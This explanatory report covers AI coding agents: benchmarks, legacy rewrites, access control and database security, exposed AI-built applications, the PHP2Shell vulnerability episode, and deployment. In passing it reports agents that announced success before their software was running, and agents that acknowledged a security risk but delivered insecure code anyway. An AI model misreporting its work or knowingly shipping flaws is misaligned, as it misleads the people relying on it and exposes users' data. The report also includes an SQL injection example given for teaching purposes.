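Ren, Zou and colleagues (2026) set much larger tasks in *SaaSBench*. SaaS, or software as a service, means programs that customers use over the internet. They asked agents to build, from scratch, equivalents of 30 open-source products, including Cal.com for scheduling and OpenEMR for health records. The requirements average 4,363 lines. A separate file covers details that the requirements leave open, such as what exactly happens when a user deletes something.

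The agent works alone for up to three hours in a container, an isolated environment with the programming languages and database already installed. It has to write the application, install the libraries it needs, set up the database tables, create three test users and start the server. A grading program then runs 5,370 checks across the 30 tasks, in order of dependency. For a discussion forum, for example, it tests whether a user can reply to a topic only after it has created one. If a check fails, the grader skips the checks that depend on it and awards no points for them. Ren and colleagues confirmed that the original products could pass their own tests.

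Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code had the best result in May, at 20.7%. Eight models averaged 11.6% in the same program. Opus 4.7 scored 9% on the six productivity tasks, which include scheduling, and 7% on the four workflow platforms, which include health records. These group averages are rough because each agent tried each task only once.

Ren and colleagues classified 480 units of work by two agents to find out where the work broke down. In 63.5% of them, the software never ran stably. In another 32.1%, it answered requests but lacked something basic, such as complete database tables or a reliable login. Incomplete business rules were the main problem in only 3.8%. They conclude that the main bottleneck is configuring a system's many parts and getting them to work together. The causes they list include conflicting libraries, wrong network ports, failed database changes, and agents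 that announced success before the software was running.

The combined 95.6% is good evidence that setup often fails, but it doesn't show that business rules are easy for agents, because most agents never got as far as those rules. Missing tables and broken logins are partly ordinary coding errors. Some agents also stopped early. In OpenHands, an open-source agent program, GPT-5.4 averaged 36 steps and used about seven minutes of the three hours allowed. Anyone watching would have told it that the server was down, and Ren and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on what the same tools achieve with a person's help. Stronger models have come out since May, so the best agents would probably score well above 20.7% today.

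### Working with old code

In both benchmarks the agent starts with an empty folder, but most software work does not. *The system around the code* (Siddiqi, 2026) cites software engineer Robert Glass's estimate that maintenance makes up 40 to 80 percent of the cost of software. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) points out that the code in an old system no longer fully describes how the system behaves. ("Brownfield" means building on a site that already has something on it.) Other teams may depend on behaviour that nobody documented. An unsupervised agent can produce a change that "works" but has the wrong design and fragile tests.

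A survey of companies with such systems found serious trouble. The research firm Coleman Parkes carried it out for the software company Undo, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). In July and August it questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports the main results:

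- 81% had had an incident or outage in the previous six months that they linked to AI coding tools.
- 79% said they released software no faster than before AI.
- Their engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week on debugging and 9.8 on producing code.
- 35% of AI-written code went into production before the team fully understood it.

Undo sells software that records everything a program does so that an agent can trace a failure to its cause, so it profits if companies believe debugging has become the bottleneck. In the 81%, a company with one incident counts the same as a company with fifty. The 16.9 hours alone can't show that AI has increased debugging, because engineers who maintain old systems have always spent much of their week debugging. The 79% is more convincing because it agrees with the small rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues measured without relying on opinions.

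### Agents that replace old systems

Other evidence suggests that some work on existing systems is getting much easier. In September, *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, by the French AI company Mistral, described a project for a European energy operator. The operator's simulator of underground reservoirs was 40,000 lines of Fortran 77, a 1970s version of the programming language, with no tests or central documentation. Mistral's engineers first built a harness that checks whether the old and new programs produce matching numbers. They then had agents document the old code and rewrite it in C++, a more modern language, with people reviewing the work.

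GitHub carried out a larger migration on much newer code. It used Copilot to rewrite the program that runs its Copilot agent, producing 800,000 lines of Rust code. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of that size "wasn't affordable before agents". Line counts don't measure the human hours behind a rewrite, and Mistral and GitHub both sell the tools they used. But Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, lists Shopify and Discord, which don't sell coding agents, among the companies replacing large parts of their apps, and attributes the trend to AI. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky had called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make.

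Migrations suit agents unusually well because the old program shows most of what the new one should do. Mistral's engineers did not need anyone to remember why a formula looked odd as long as the old and new programs produced the same numbers. The clinic can check its first booking system only against its staff's answers, but if it ever replaces that system, it can run the old and new versions on the same requests and compare the results.

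Even a migration involves work that agents haven't removed. In *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time*, Mitic and Kelly-Fenton (2026) describe an agent that makes the same kind of change across thousands of Spotify's projects, and how its pull requests created a bottleneck. According to Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects*, such projects take months, and their pace depends on how quickly an organisation can approve the changes and switch over. The new system then has to keep changing. Siddiqi cites a paper in which agents succeeded on more than 80% of isolated tasks, but on at most 38% once the software had to keep evolving.

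## Controlling who can see and do what

Every receptionist at a clinic knows that patients may not look at one another's appointments, so a manager who asks for a booking system may not think to mention this rule. Access control, which comprises authentication and authorization, puts such rules into the software. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks the security risks of web applications, put broken access control at the top of its 2025 list.

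### Login, sessions and departing staff

When Anna logs in, the server checks her password and perhaps a code from her phone. It then gives her browser a session token, a long string that the browser sends with every later request so she doesn't have to log in again for each page. Anyone who gets the token can act as Anna, so it has to travel over an encrypted connection, expire after a while and stop working when she logs out.

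Companies such as Auth0 and Clerk sell login as a service, and a small clinic is probably better off buying it than building it. The service verifies that a user is Anna, and it can usually store a role for each account, such as "patient" or "receptionist". But Anna and Ben are both patients, and only the clinic's own database links each appointment to a patient, so the builder still has to write the rule that stops Anna from seeing Ben's appointments. Roles can also overlap or end. A receptionist may be a patient at the same clinic, and a parent who manages a child's appointments loses that right when the child grows up.

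If the clinic dismisses a receptionist during a shift, disabling the account prevents another login but may not end the current session. Many systems use signed tokens, which contain the user's identity and role so that the server can accept them without consulting a database. A signed token works until it expires, often after an hour. If the server instead checks the current staff list on every request, access ends at once. The clinic must also change any password the front desk shares and cancel any calendar link that sends the day's appointments to the receptionist's phone. No error message appears if somebody forgets one of these steps.

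### One digit in a web address

Anna opens her appointment and notices that the address of the page ends in /appointments/4127. She changes the 7 to an 8 and presses Enter. On the server, this code handles the request:

```
show_appointment(id):
    user = the user this session token belongs to
    if there is no such user:
        reply "Please log in"
    appointment = find the appointment with this id
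    reply with appointment
```

Anna is logged in, so the server sends her appointment 4128, which is Ben's, together with the reason for his visit. The code establishes who she is but never compares her with the appointment. The missing step is an ownership check:

```
    appointment = find the appointment with this id
    if there is no such appointment
            or appointment.patient_id is not user.id:
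        reply "Not found"
    reply with appointment
```

The reply is the same whether the appointment belongs to someone else or doesn't exist, so Anna can't find out which numbers are in use. Replacing 4128 with a long random number would make Ben's web address hard to guess. But web addresses end up in emails and browser histories, so the server would still need the check.

The check is short, but every route (a kind of request that the server answers) needs one. Besides the page itself, the clinic's system may have routes for cancelling, downloading a confirmation and showing the list in a phone app. Hiding a button doesn't protect a route, since anyone can send the request without it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes an application in which an agent wrote a check for a new group of routes and left 11 older ones unprotected.

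### Row-level security

The database can apply the rule itself, so that one forgotten check on the server doesn't expose anything. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has a feature for this called row-level security. These commands turn it on for the appointments table and let patients read their own rows:

```sql
ALTER TABLE appointments ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_appointments ON appointments
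  FOR SELECT
  USING (patient_id = auth.uid());
```

The function `auth.uid()` comes from Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, and returns the logged-in user's identifier. PostgreSQL checks the condition in the last line for each row and leaves out the rows that fail it, so Anna gets only her own appointments even if she asks for all of them. Once row-level security is on, a table without any policy returns no rows to ordinary users.

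Many vibe-coded applications use Supabase because it is easy to set up. Their pages typically query the database straight from the browser, with a key that anyone can find in the page's source code. There is no server code in between, so the database's access policies are the only protection. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the key is safe to publish if those policies are right, but gives anyone full access to the database if there are none.

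A PostgreSQL table can have a row-level security policy and still expose every row. PostgreSQL combines ordinary policies with "or", so if an agent clears an error message by adding a second policy whose condition is always true, every row becomes readable despite the stricter policy. The table's owner also bypasses row-level security by default, so the policies don't protect a server that connects as the owner.

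Policies also apply to whole rows. If receptionists may see appointment times but not the reasons for visits, the simplest solution is to move the reasons to a separate table. If a policy lets Anna update her row to cancel, she can also set the "fee waived" column to true unless a separate rule prevents it.

When several clinics share one database, each row needs a clinic number, and every policy for staff has to compare it with the clinics where the user works. A server can check the user's rights and still apply them to the wrong clinic. *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8* describes a similar flaw that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in Supabase's dashboard. Each request named an organisation and a project. The server used the organisation's settings to decide how much data an AI assistant could read, then let the assistant read from the project without checking that it belonged to that organisation.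 Someone in two organisations could name the one with looser settings together with a project from the other. If clinic software had the same flaw, a doctor who works at two clinics could open a record at one using their rights at the other.

### Twenty cases to check

Before anyone can write the policies, the clinic has to decide what each person may do. Four roles and five actions give 20 cases, and one clinic might fill them in like this:

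| Action | Patient | Receptionist | Doctor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See an appointment's time | Own | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the reason for the visit | Own | No | Own patients | No |
| Cancel an appointment | Own | Yes | Own patients | Yes |
| Waive a late fee | No | No | No | Yes |
| Add a staff account | No | No | No | Yes |

Another clinic might reasonably let receptionists read the reasons to judge how long a visit will take. An agent without this table has to guess which rule the clinic wants.

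The five cases marked "own" each need two tests, one with the user's own record or patient and one with somebody else's, which brings the total to 25 tests. If several clinics share the database, the nine things that staff may do each need another test with a different clinic's record. Five more tests check that a visitor who hasn't logged in can't do any of the five actions. That makes 39 tests, and the correct result in 27 of them is a refusal.

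Ordinary tests cover the other 12. A developer checks that Anna can see her appointment and that the manager can waive a fee, because those are the features in the description. All 12 pass even if the code contains no ownership checks. An agent that overlooked a rule when writing the code will probably also overlook it when writing the tests.

Deng and colleagues attribute 55% of the vulnerabilities they found to broken "hidden security rules", requirements that safe software has to meet but that the user's request didn't mention. Breaking these rules often has no visible effect.

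Once the clinic has filled in the table, an agent can turn it into automatic tests. The tests have to send requests directly to the server or the database, because a test that clicks through the pages can't press a hidden button.

The table will also need exceptions. The "own patients" rule will fail the first time a doctor covers for a sick colleague. Hospital systems often let the covering doctor open the record after entering a reason, and somebody reviews the log afterwards.

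### Exposed applications built with AI

The best-known flaw of this kind came to light in March 2025, according to *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025). Lovable, a company whose AI builds web applications from a description, had produced many applications that lacked secure row-level policies. In some projects, according to *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025), the policies didn't match the business logic. Strangers could read personal data and credentials using only the public key, and in some projects they could also write to the database.

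The official record, NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, covers Lovable's product up to 15 April 2025 and marks the entry as disputed. Lovable holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data, which is a heavy responsibility for people who chose the product because they can't write code.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had the same flaw in early 2026. The security company Wiz found the public key in the site's code, and the database had no row-level security. Fortune (2026) reports that the key gave access to about 1.5 million of the agents' passwords, tens of thousands of email addresses, and private messages. Anyone could also change almost everything in the database. Wiz's researcher said the site was "completely vibe-coded with zero human touch" and that many other vibe-coded applications had the same exposure.

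Several security firms have since scanned large numbers of applications, and UpGuard published the broadest scan in September 2026. According to Abbi Labs, which sells similar checks, UpGuard used BuiltWith, a catalogue of the technology behind websites, and Google's Chrome UX Report to find about 300,000 websites that use Supabase. It then used each site's public key to query for a table called "users". In 16,326 databases, anyone could read some of the tables, and 9,104 of those databases held personal data.

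*Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that UpGuard blames applications designed by AI coding agents for the exposed data. But the sample was not limited to AI-built websites, so its rate of about 5% is not a rate for AI-built software.

KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports on a study by the Hamburg firm Crissy Field that looked only at Lovable projects. The firm found 159,041 of them in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and examined the 34,545 that store their data in Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database entries to a visitor who hadn't logged in. That is often harmless, since a shop, for example, has to show its products to strangers. In 7,403 cases the entries included email addresses, though some were public contact details or test data. Crissy Field also found more than 1,000 records with passport numbers.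 The firm sells security reviews, and it says its sample doesn't represent all Lovable applications.

Sometimes the cause is a default setting rather than a faulty policy. *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Israeli firm Red Access said it had found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, of which about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. Some of these tools made an application public unless the user changed the setting.

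The rates vary widely. KIberblick mentions a May check of 670 German websites that found almost half of the Supabase databases open, against UpGuard's 5%. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) counts findings of every kind, even low-severity and "informational" ones, and only 16% of its sites had a critical flaw. None of these figures has a comparison group of hand-written applications, so they can't show that AI has made such errors more common per application. They do show that thousands of live databases are open to strangers and that the problem persisted long after Palmer's warning.

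Deng and colleagues looked at fewer applications in more depth. They randomly chose 200 of the 984 open-source web applications that were online and had at least 90% of their code written by Claude Code or Lovable. Each application went through four AI audits, and the researchers kept only the reported flaws that two researchers independently judged exploitable. Of the 200 applications, 128 (64%) had at least one access-control flaw, more than had any other type of flaw. The researchers rated 79% of these access-control flaws as high or critical in severity.

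One of the 200 was a healthcare provider's platform that exposed a large volume of customer information. Another application's login route accepted anyone who entered a registered email address, with a comment leaving the password check for later. The sample excludes private code, so the rate for business systems could differ, but some of these applications were clearly serving real customers.

### How well models handle authorization

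Some models are now good at following an access rule that somebody has written down. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tested models on writing database queries for users whose roles limited what they could see. A small part of the study limited users to certain rows, such as a single department's, and used 298 combinations of question and role from five databases. The violation rate was 50% for DeepSeek-Coder, a model line that began in 2023, 26% for GPT-4o-mini from 2024, and 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. These models differ in size and maker as well as age, so the improvement over time may be smaller than it looks. Even 3% would be too high for a program that queries patient records all day, so it would be wise to have row-level security in the database to block the bad queries.

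The harder test is whether an agent applies a rule that nobody mentioned. Deng and colleagues selected 70 vulnerabilities from their audit, restored each project to its state before the mistake, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. The 70 cover all kinds of flaws, not only access control. The agent ran on 2026 versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and made three attempts at each task in each setting.

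| Setting | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Mid-range model (Terra), short request | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (Sol) | 26.2% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has extra security instructions installed | 11.9% |
| Request includes detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The stronger model did no better than the mid-range one, while a few words about production cut the rate by more than half. The model evidently had much of the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it unasked. In 90 of the 434 runs where a flaw came back, the agent acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. The detailed instructions probably made things worse because the agent followed them more literally and used less of its own judgment. A clinic manager who writes a long specification without access rules may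 therefore get a less secure system than one who writes a short specification. The rates are higher than they would be for ordinary tasks because an agent had already made each of these mistakes once.

*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) also found that asking for security helps. Andročec had six applications built twice from the same description, once with a section of security requirements added. Testing confirmed 51 flaws in the versions without that section and 24 in the versions with it, and none of the 24 was high or critical severity. This is weak evidence on its own, because he generated each version only once.

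AI can also look for missing checks in finished code. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and Melo, 2026) argues that an agent left to itself searches without direction, so its system has agents first map every route to the code behind it. The paper tests the system on 30 published access-control flaws from 2025 or later, each with the change that fixed it. The system flagged 19, but it also flagged the repaired versions of two, which suggests it hadn't identified the error in those cases and leaves 17 of 30. A second AI confirmed only 51% of everything the system reported, so a developer would have to sort through many doubtful warnings. The flaws came from 25 existing projects, and finding them is probably harder than noticing that a table has no policy at all.

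### Defaults, scanners and declared policies

Much of the damage so far came from databases with no effective access rules, and better tools can prevent that without better models. Since 30 October 2026, Supabase has kept new tables off its public interface unless somebody grants access, according to Abbi Labs. Its dashboard also lists open tables. Lovable runs a quick scan for problems, including missing access rules, whenever a user publishes an application. *One query to audit the PostgreSQL row-level security* (Naryzhnykh, 2026), by someone who takes over applications made with Lovable and similar tools, shows how to audit a database's policies with a single query.

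These protections work best when they don't depend on the user. Lovable's more thorough scan starts only when the user asks for it, and the company says its scans can't guarantee complete security. Tables that existed before Supabase's change keep their old access. For a new table, the builder or an agent still has to grant access and write a policy so that the application can get its data. The quickest policy that makes the page work lets everybody read the data.

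Another approach is to declare all the rules in one place instead of repeating them in each route. Row-level security does this inside the database. Tools such as Open Policy Agent and OpenFGA do it for a whole application, and *Reparo* (2026) is about ways to generate and validate such policies automatically. A reviewer can then compare a page or two of policies with the clinic's table of 20 cases, and nobody has to remember to add the ownership check to every new route.

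The errors most likely to remain are rules that work as written but are wrong for the clinic. A scanner can detect that the appointments table has no policy, or that a policy's condition is always true, but not that receptionists at this clinic shouldn't see the reasons for visits, because clinics differ on this. It also can't detect that a doctor left last week if nobody has updated the staff list.

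An agent could ask the manager about all 20 cases in a few minutes and then write the policies and the tests. But the manager would need to know the answers, and might find that the two doctors who own the clinic disagree about them.

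## Finding and fixing other security flaws

A clinic's software could pass all 39 access tests and still let an attacker steal patients' data through mistakes unrelated to roles and permissions. The search for these mistakes starts before anyone writes code, with threat modelling, which means listing what somebody might want from the system, how they could get it and what would stop them. A criminal might want health records to extort money from the clinic. A prankster might book every slot on Monday under invented names. A violent ex-partner might want to know where Anna will be at 10:20, so even appointment times are sensitive.

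An agent can draft such a list in a minute, but the clinic has to decide which threats are worth preventing. For example, limiting each phone number to three open bookings would stop the prankster, but it would also keep a mother of four from booking appointments for all her children at once.

### A lookup page that passes its tests

Suppose patients who have lost their confirmation email can type their booking reference into a page and see the time. The server builds its database query by joining pieces of text:

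```
query = "SELECT time, doctor FROM appointments WHERE reference = '" + typed + "'"
database.run(query)
```

If Anna types `K7M2Q9`, she gets her appointment. If she mistypes it, she gets nothing. A developer who tests both cases will find that the page works. But a stranger can type `x' OR 'a'='a`, and the database then receives this:

```
SELECT time, doctor FROM appointments WHERE reference = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
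```

The quotation mark after the x ends the reference early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since "a" always equals "a", it returns every appointment in the table. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of database queries. The fix is to send the command and the typed text separately:

```
query = "SELECT time, doctor FROM appointments WHERE reference = %s"
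database.run(query, [typed])
```

The database now looks for a booking whose reference is literally `x' OR 'a'='a` and finds none. Both versions give Anna the same answer.

The same confusion of data and commands can happen in a browser. If the doctor's page includes the reason for a visit exactly as the patient typed it, the patient can type a small program that will run in the doctor's browser with the doctor's permissions. The page has to convert the text so that the browser displays it without running it.

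### Other people's code and forgotten keys

Most of the code in a web application comes from libraries, which are packages that other people wrote. The booking system might use one to send emails and another to draw the calendar, and each may depend on dozens more. A flaw in any of them can make the clinic's system vulnerable. When an agent picks a library, somebody should check that it is still maintained and that it is the intended package, because attackers publish malicious ones under similar names.

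Agents and people also leave secrets in code. The quickest way to make card payments work is to paste the payment company's secret key into the program. If the code later goes into a public project on GitHub, anyone can copy the key. Deleting the line leaves the key in the project's history, so the clinic has to cancel the key and get a new one. Automatic scanners catch many such keys, because the keys often follow a recognisable pattern.

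### Scoring function and security separately

Ordinary tests miss these flaws, so some benchmarks run a second set of tests for security. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) has models write the server side of 28 applications in each of 14 programming environments, making 392 tasks. It checks that each program works and then attacks it. Of the 11 models it tested in early 2025, even the flagship ones rarely produced code that was both correct and secure.

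*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 combinations of agent and model on 186 feature requests from real open-source projects. With Claude 4 Sonnet in the agent program SWE-agent, 57% of the solutions worked and only 11.8% were secure. Security mistakes were unusually likely on these tasks because the study chose features for which a human programmer had originally written vulnerable code. Those programmers would have scored zero on security.

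Newer models do better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites the published BaxBench scores of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, for three versions of the request. The last column divides the second score by the first.

| Request | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 86% | 56% | 65% |
| Task plus "follow security best practices" | 85% | 66% | 78% |
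| Task plus instructions to avoid the weaknesses that the tests check | 81% | 69% | 85% |

Farinha also tested the later Opus 4.7 in Claude Code on the 28 applications, without any security reminder. In one web framework, 23 of the programs worked, and 16 of those (70%) were secure. In another, 24 worked and 18 of those (75%) were secure. Both shares are higher than the 65% for Opus 4.5, but a difference of two or three programs could easily be chance.

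More than half of the programs are now both correct and secure, a clear improvement since early 2025. But 25% to 35% of working programs still fail the security tests when the request doesn't mention security. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the way two of the 28 applications are tested means they can never count as secure. None of these runs used the strongest models of late 2026. A stronger model may not help much by itself, since Deng and colleagues found that the strongest version of GPT-5.6 repeated old flaws as often as the mid-range one.

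The two scores differ mainly because of the hidden security rules that Deng and colleagues described. An agent can notice a broken button by running its program, but it can't notice a broken security rule that way. Farinha distinguishes failures of capability, where the model can't write the safe version, from failures of specification, where nobody told it that the property was required. The table above supports the second explanation, because a short generic reminder raised the joint score by ten points. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that hints about the vulnerability did not solve the problem. Their agents used older models and were adding features to existing projects, where a secure change may depend on code elsewhere. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

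### Giving agents the requirements

Farinha's main experiment, from October 2026, tested whether an agent writes safer code if it receives a list of security requirements when it starts. The requirements come from a manual that Farinha wrote. A program searches the manual for terms from the task and returns the matching requirements, each with an identifier and its source. The program supplies no code examples and has no information about the tests.

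The first benchmark, DualGauge, consists of short programming tasks, and an AI judges the results of running the code. Farinha chose 59 Python tasks at random and gave them to Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, with and without the requirements. In the second, BaxBench, Opus 4.5 wrote each of the 28 applications in a single reply.

| Measure | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DualGauge: passed all security tests | 26 of 59 | 46 of 59 |
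| DualGauge: passed all functional tests | 25 of 59 | 20 of 59 |
| DualGauge: passed both | 12 of 59 | 18 of 59 |
| BaxBench: works | 26 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| BaxBench: works and is secure | 17 of 28 | 18 of 28 |

Security improved on both BaxBench and DualGauge, although only the DualGauge gain was statistically significant. On BaxBench, 86% of the working programs were secure, about the same as when the request listed the weaknesses in advance (85%). But fewer programs worked, so the number that passed both the functional and security tests did not rise significantly on either benchmark.

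Farinha then examined each failure. On BaxBench, six of the model's applications worked without the requirements but failed with them. Two contained real mistakes, one a check that rejected all valid input and the other a call to a library that wasn't installed. The remaining four were stricter than the tests expected. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1". Another would not start with the benchmark's 11-character secret. A third rejected requests with an extra field, and the fourth rejected a request that didn't specify its content type.

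On DualGauge, the code for 23 tasks passed all the security tests only when the model was given the requirements, and for 17 of those tasks it failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributes seven of the 17 failures to strict code of this kind, four to details missing from the task description, four to problems running the code, and two to model errors.

Blaming the test for "pass1" is reasonable. The extra field is less clear, because a real system may have to accept it. If the clinic's patient-record system adds an undocumented field to its messages, strict code will reject them all, and somebody will have to decide whether to loosen the rule.

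The requirements also produced protections that no test checked. Of the 28 BaxBench programs, 16 limited how fast or how much a visitor could use the system, which might have slowed down the prankster. None did when written without the requirements. These limits were identified by searching the code's text, so they may not all work. The requirements also had gaps. In one application, none of the 41 requirements covered a kind of slow text search that an attacker can use to stall the server, and the program failed the test for it.

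These results come from one person testing his own manual, with one attempt per task. Outside experts haven't reviewed the manual's content, and Farinha had already used 33 of the 59 DualGauge tasks in trial runs while adjusting the instructions. The direction of the effect is still believable because the BaxBench leaderboard and two earlier studies of security instructions, by Deng and colleagues and by Andročec, show an effect in the same direction.

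### Old flaws that people missed

AI is also finding flaws in code that people wrote and reviewed long ago. In gyptazy's *Programming After AI*, an infrastructure engineer describes bugs in operating systems and other basic software that survived years of audits and were then found within days. Many depend on rare combinations of events, which tired reviewers miss but a program can keep checking for.

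Finding such flaws has become cheap. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that the security firm Searchlight Cyber gave a version of that OpenAI model the source code of WordPress, the widely used website software, and asked it to find a way for a visitor who hadn't logged in to run commands on the server. The model found an SQL injection, the same kind of flaw as in the clinic's lookup page, and turned it into full control in just over ten hours, at a cost of about $25.

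### The PHP emergency of October 2026

WordPress is written in PHP, an open-source programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. In 2024 PHP had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the reported problems, a developer noticed another. If a request hit its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. Nobody knew how to exploit this.

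According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team then worked out several fixes, but each could have broken existing programs, let attackers crash sites in a new way, or required changes to many third-party add-ons. The team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls this delay "a structural failure".

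On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP in a programme run by OpenAI. Twelve days later it reported a way to exploit a flaw in PHP to run commands on a server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and Wiz reported it on 24 August. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, while Google-owned Wiz used that model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A second critical flaw involved the way PHP recovers from fatal errors, and the two flaws became known as PHP2Shell. On the most exposed type of server, the first flaw could let an attacker in before any of the website's own code ran, so even a perfect booking system would not have been safe.

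The PHP team planned to release the fixes on 22 October and told only a group of partners beforehand. On 20 October the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports the foundation's account of the leak. Calif mistakenly published a video of the attack, and people kept sharing it after the firm deleted it. Then Chainguard, a distributor that had received the fix early, published it before the agreed time, which let attackers study it while other users were still waiting. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions. PHP released the updates on 21 October, a day early.

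Cybersecurity agencies in the EU and Britain advised organisations to take systems offline, and companies and governments shut down hundreds of websites. TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?* lists Wikipedia and the Internet Archive as affected. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether they had received it.

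Attackers had started trying to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, days before the patches, and mass activity followed soon after the release, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that the widespread break-ins many feared were largely averted. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't show that it had, because the shutdowns and the rush to update probably kept that number low.

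The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a larger attack on 25 October, which the security firm Dream discovered and tentatively linked to China. The attackers found about 19,000 firewalls whose control pages were open to the internet, picked 240 promising targets from them and took over 25 servers, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. Dream found signs of AI assistance, including an installed copy of Claude Code and a hacking tool connected to the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi.

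### Whether defenders or attackers gain first

OpenAI calls the present a "Defender's Window", a period when AI finds serious flaws before criminals do. The company sells the models and has committed $1 billion to subsidised access for defenders, so it has an interest in this view. The PHP case partly supports it, because maintainers knew about the danger ten weeks before the public did. But Calif used only models that anyone can buy and said its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model, so a skilled attacker could have done the same.

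For defenders, finding a flaw is only the first step. The PHP case shows how unevenly AI has sped up the rest.

| Step | Time it took |
|---|---|
| From the first signs in 2024 to a proven attack | About two years |
| From the start of the AI-assisted audit to a proven attack | 12 days |
| From the report to the released fix | 71 days |
| From the release to the update on a given server | Hours, weeks or never |

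An attacker needs only a proven attack, but a server's owner is protected only after all the later steps are done, so easier discovery helps attackers more wherever those steps are slow. Releasing a fix also gives attackers information about the flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. If the clinic updated its server every Sunday, it would have stayed open to attack for four days after the Wednesday release, while mass scanning was already under way.

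Many servers will take far longer to fix. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive the fix. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get the fix. The firewalls the attackers took over contained PHP 8.0.30, a version that no longer receives updates, and the owners could hardly have known this. The attackers also used a second flaw, in the Linux operating system, that had been public since May.

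Finding more flaws also makes more work for the people who fix them. Between 1 July and the October release, the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities and sorted through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps group and check the reports, but according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), a member of the small team reads each one and tries to reproduce it before it gets a verdict, and people work on every fix.

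One fix may not be enough. In *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, Arghire (2026) reports that another serious PHP flaw became public two days after the October release, and that its update was still on its way almost four weeks later. On 23 November, in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, Arghire (2026) described a way to reopen the attack path that the October fixes had closed.

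Defenders have the advantage when they can search the code before anyone else sees it and update every copy themselves. The builder of the clinic's own booking program can do both. The builder could have an agent attack a test copy before launch and after each change, which would cost about as much as a few coffees, or perhaps a few dozen. An outside firm is unlikely to audit a program that only one clinic uses, so a flaw the builder misses may stay there until an attacker finds it.

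The software the program runs on is harder to keep secure, because other people decide when its fixes come out. An agent could check for them every night, install them on a test copy, run the clinic's tests and then update the live server. But the receptionist who put the system online in an afternoon would first have to know that it needs updates.

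## Deploying the application, managing credentials and configuring networks

In 2025, much of the work of deploying an application took place on the websites of hosting and payment companies, which most coding assistants could not access.

### Karpathy's MenuGen

MenuGen turns a photo of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. In *Vibe coding MenuGen*, Karpathy describes building it in 2025 with the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, without writing any code. The first version, which ran on his own computer and had no working backend, took very little time. He felt 80% done, but says he was closer to 20%.

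The app needed one outside service to read the menu and another to draw the dishes. For each, he had to open an account and create an API key, a secret string that identifies a program to a service. Claude wrote requests in formats the services no longer accepted, so he copied their current documentation into the chat. Both services then restricted his new accounts to guard against fraud. OpenAI allowed only a few requests every ten minutes, which made testing slow.

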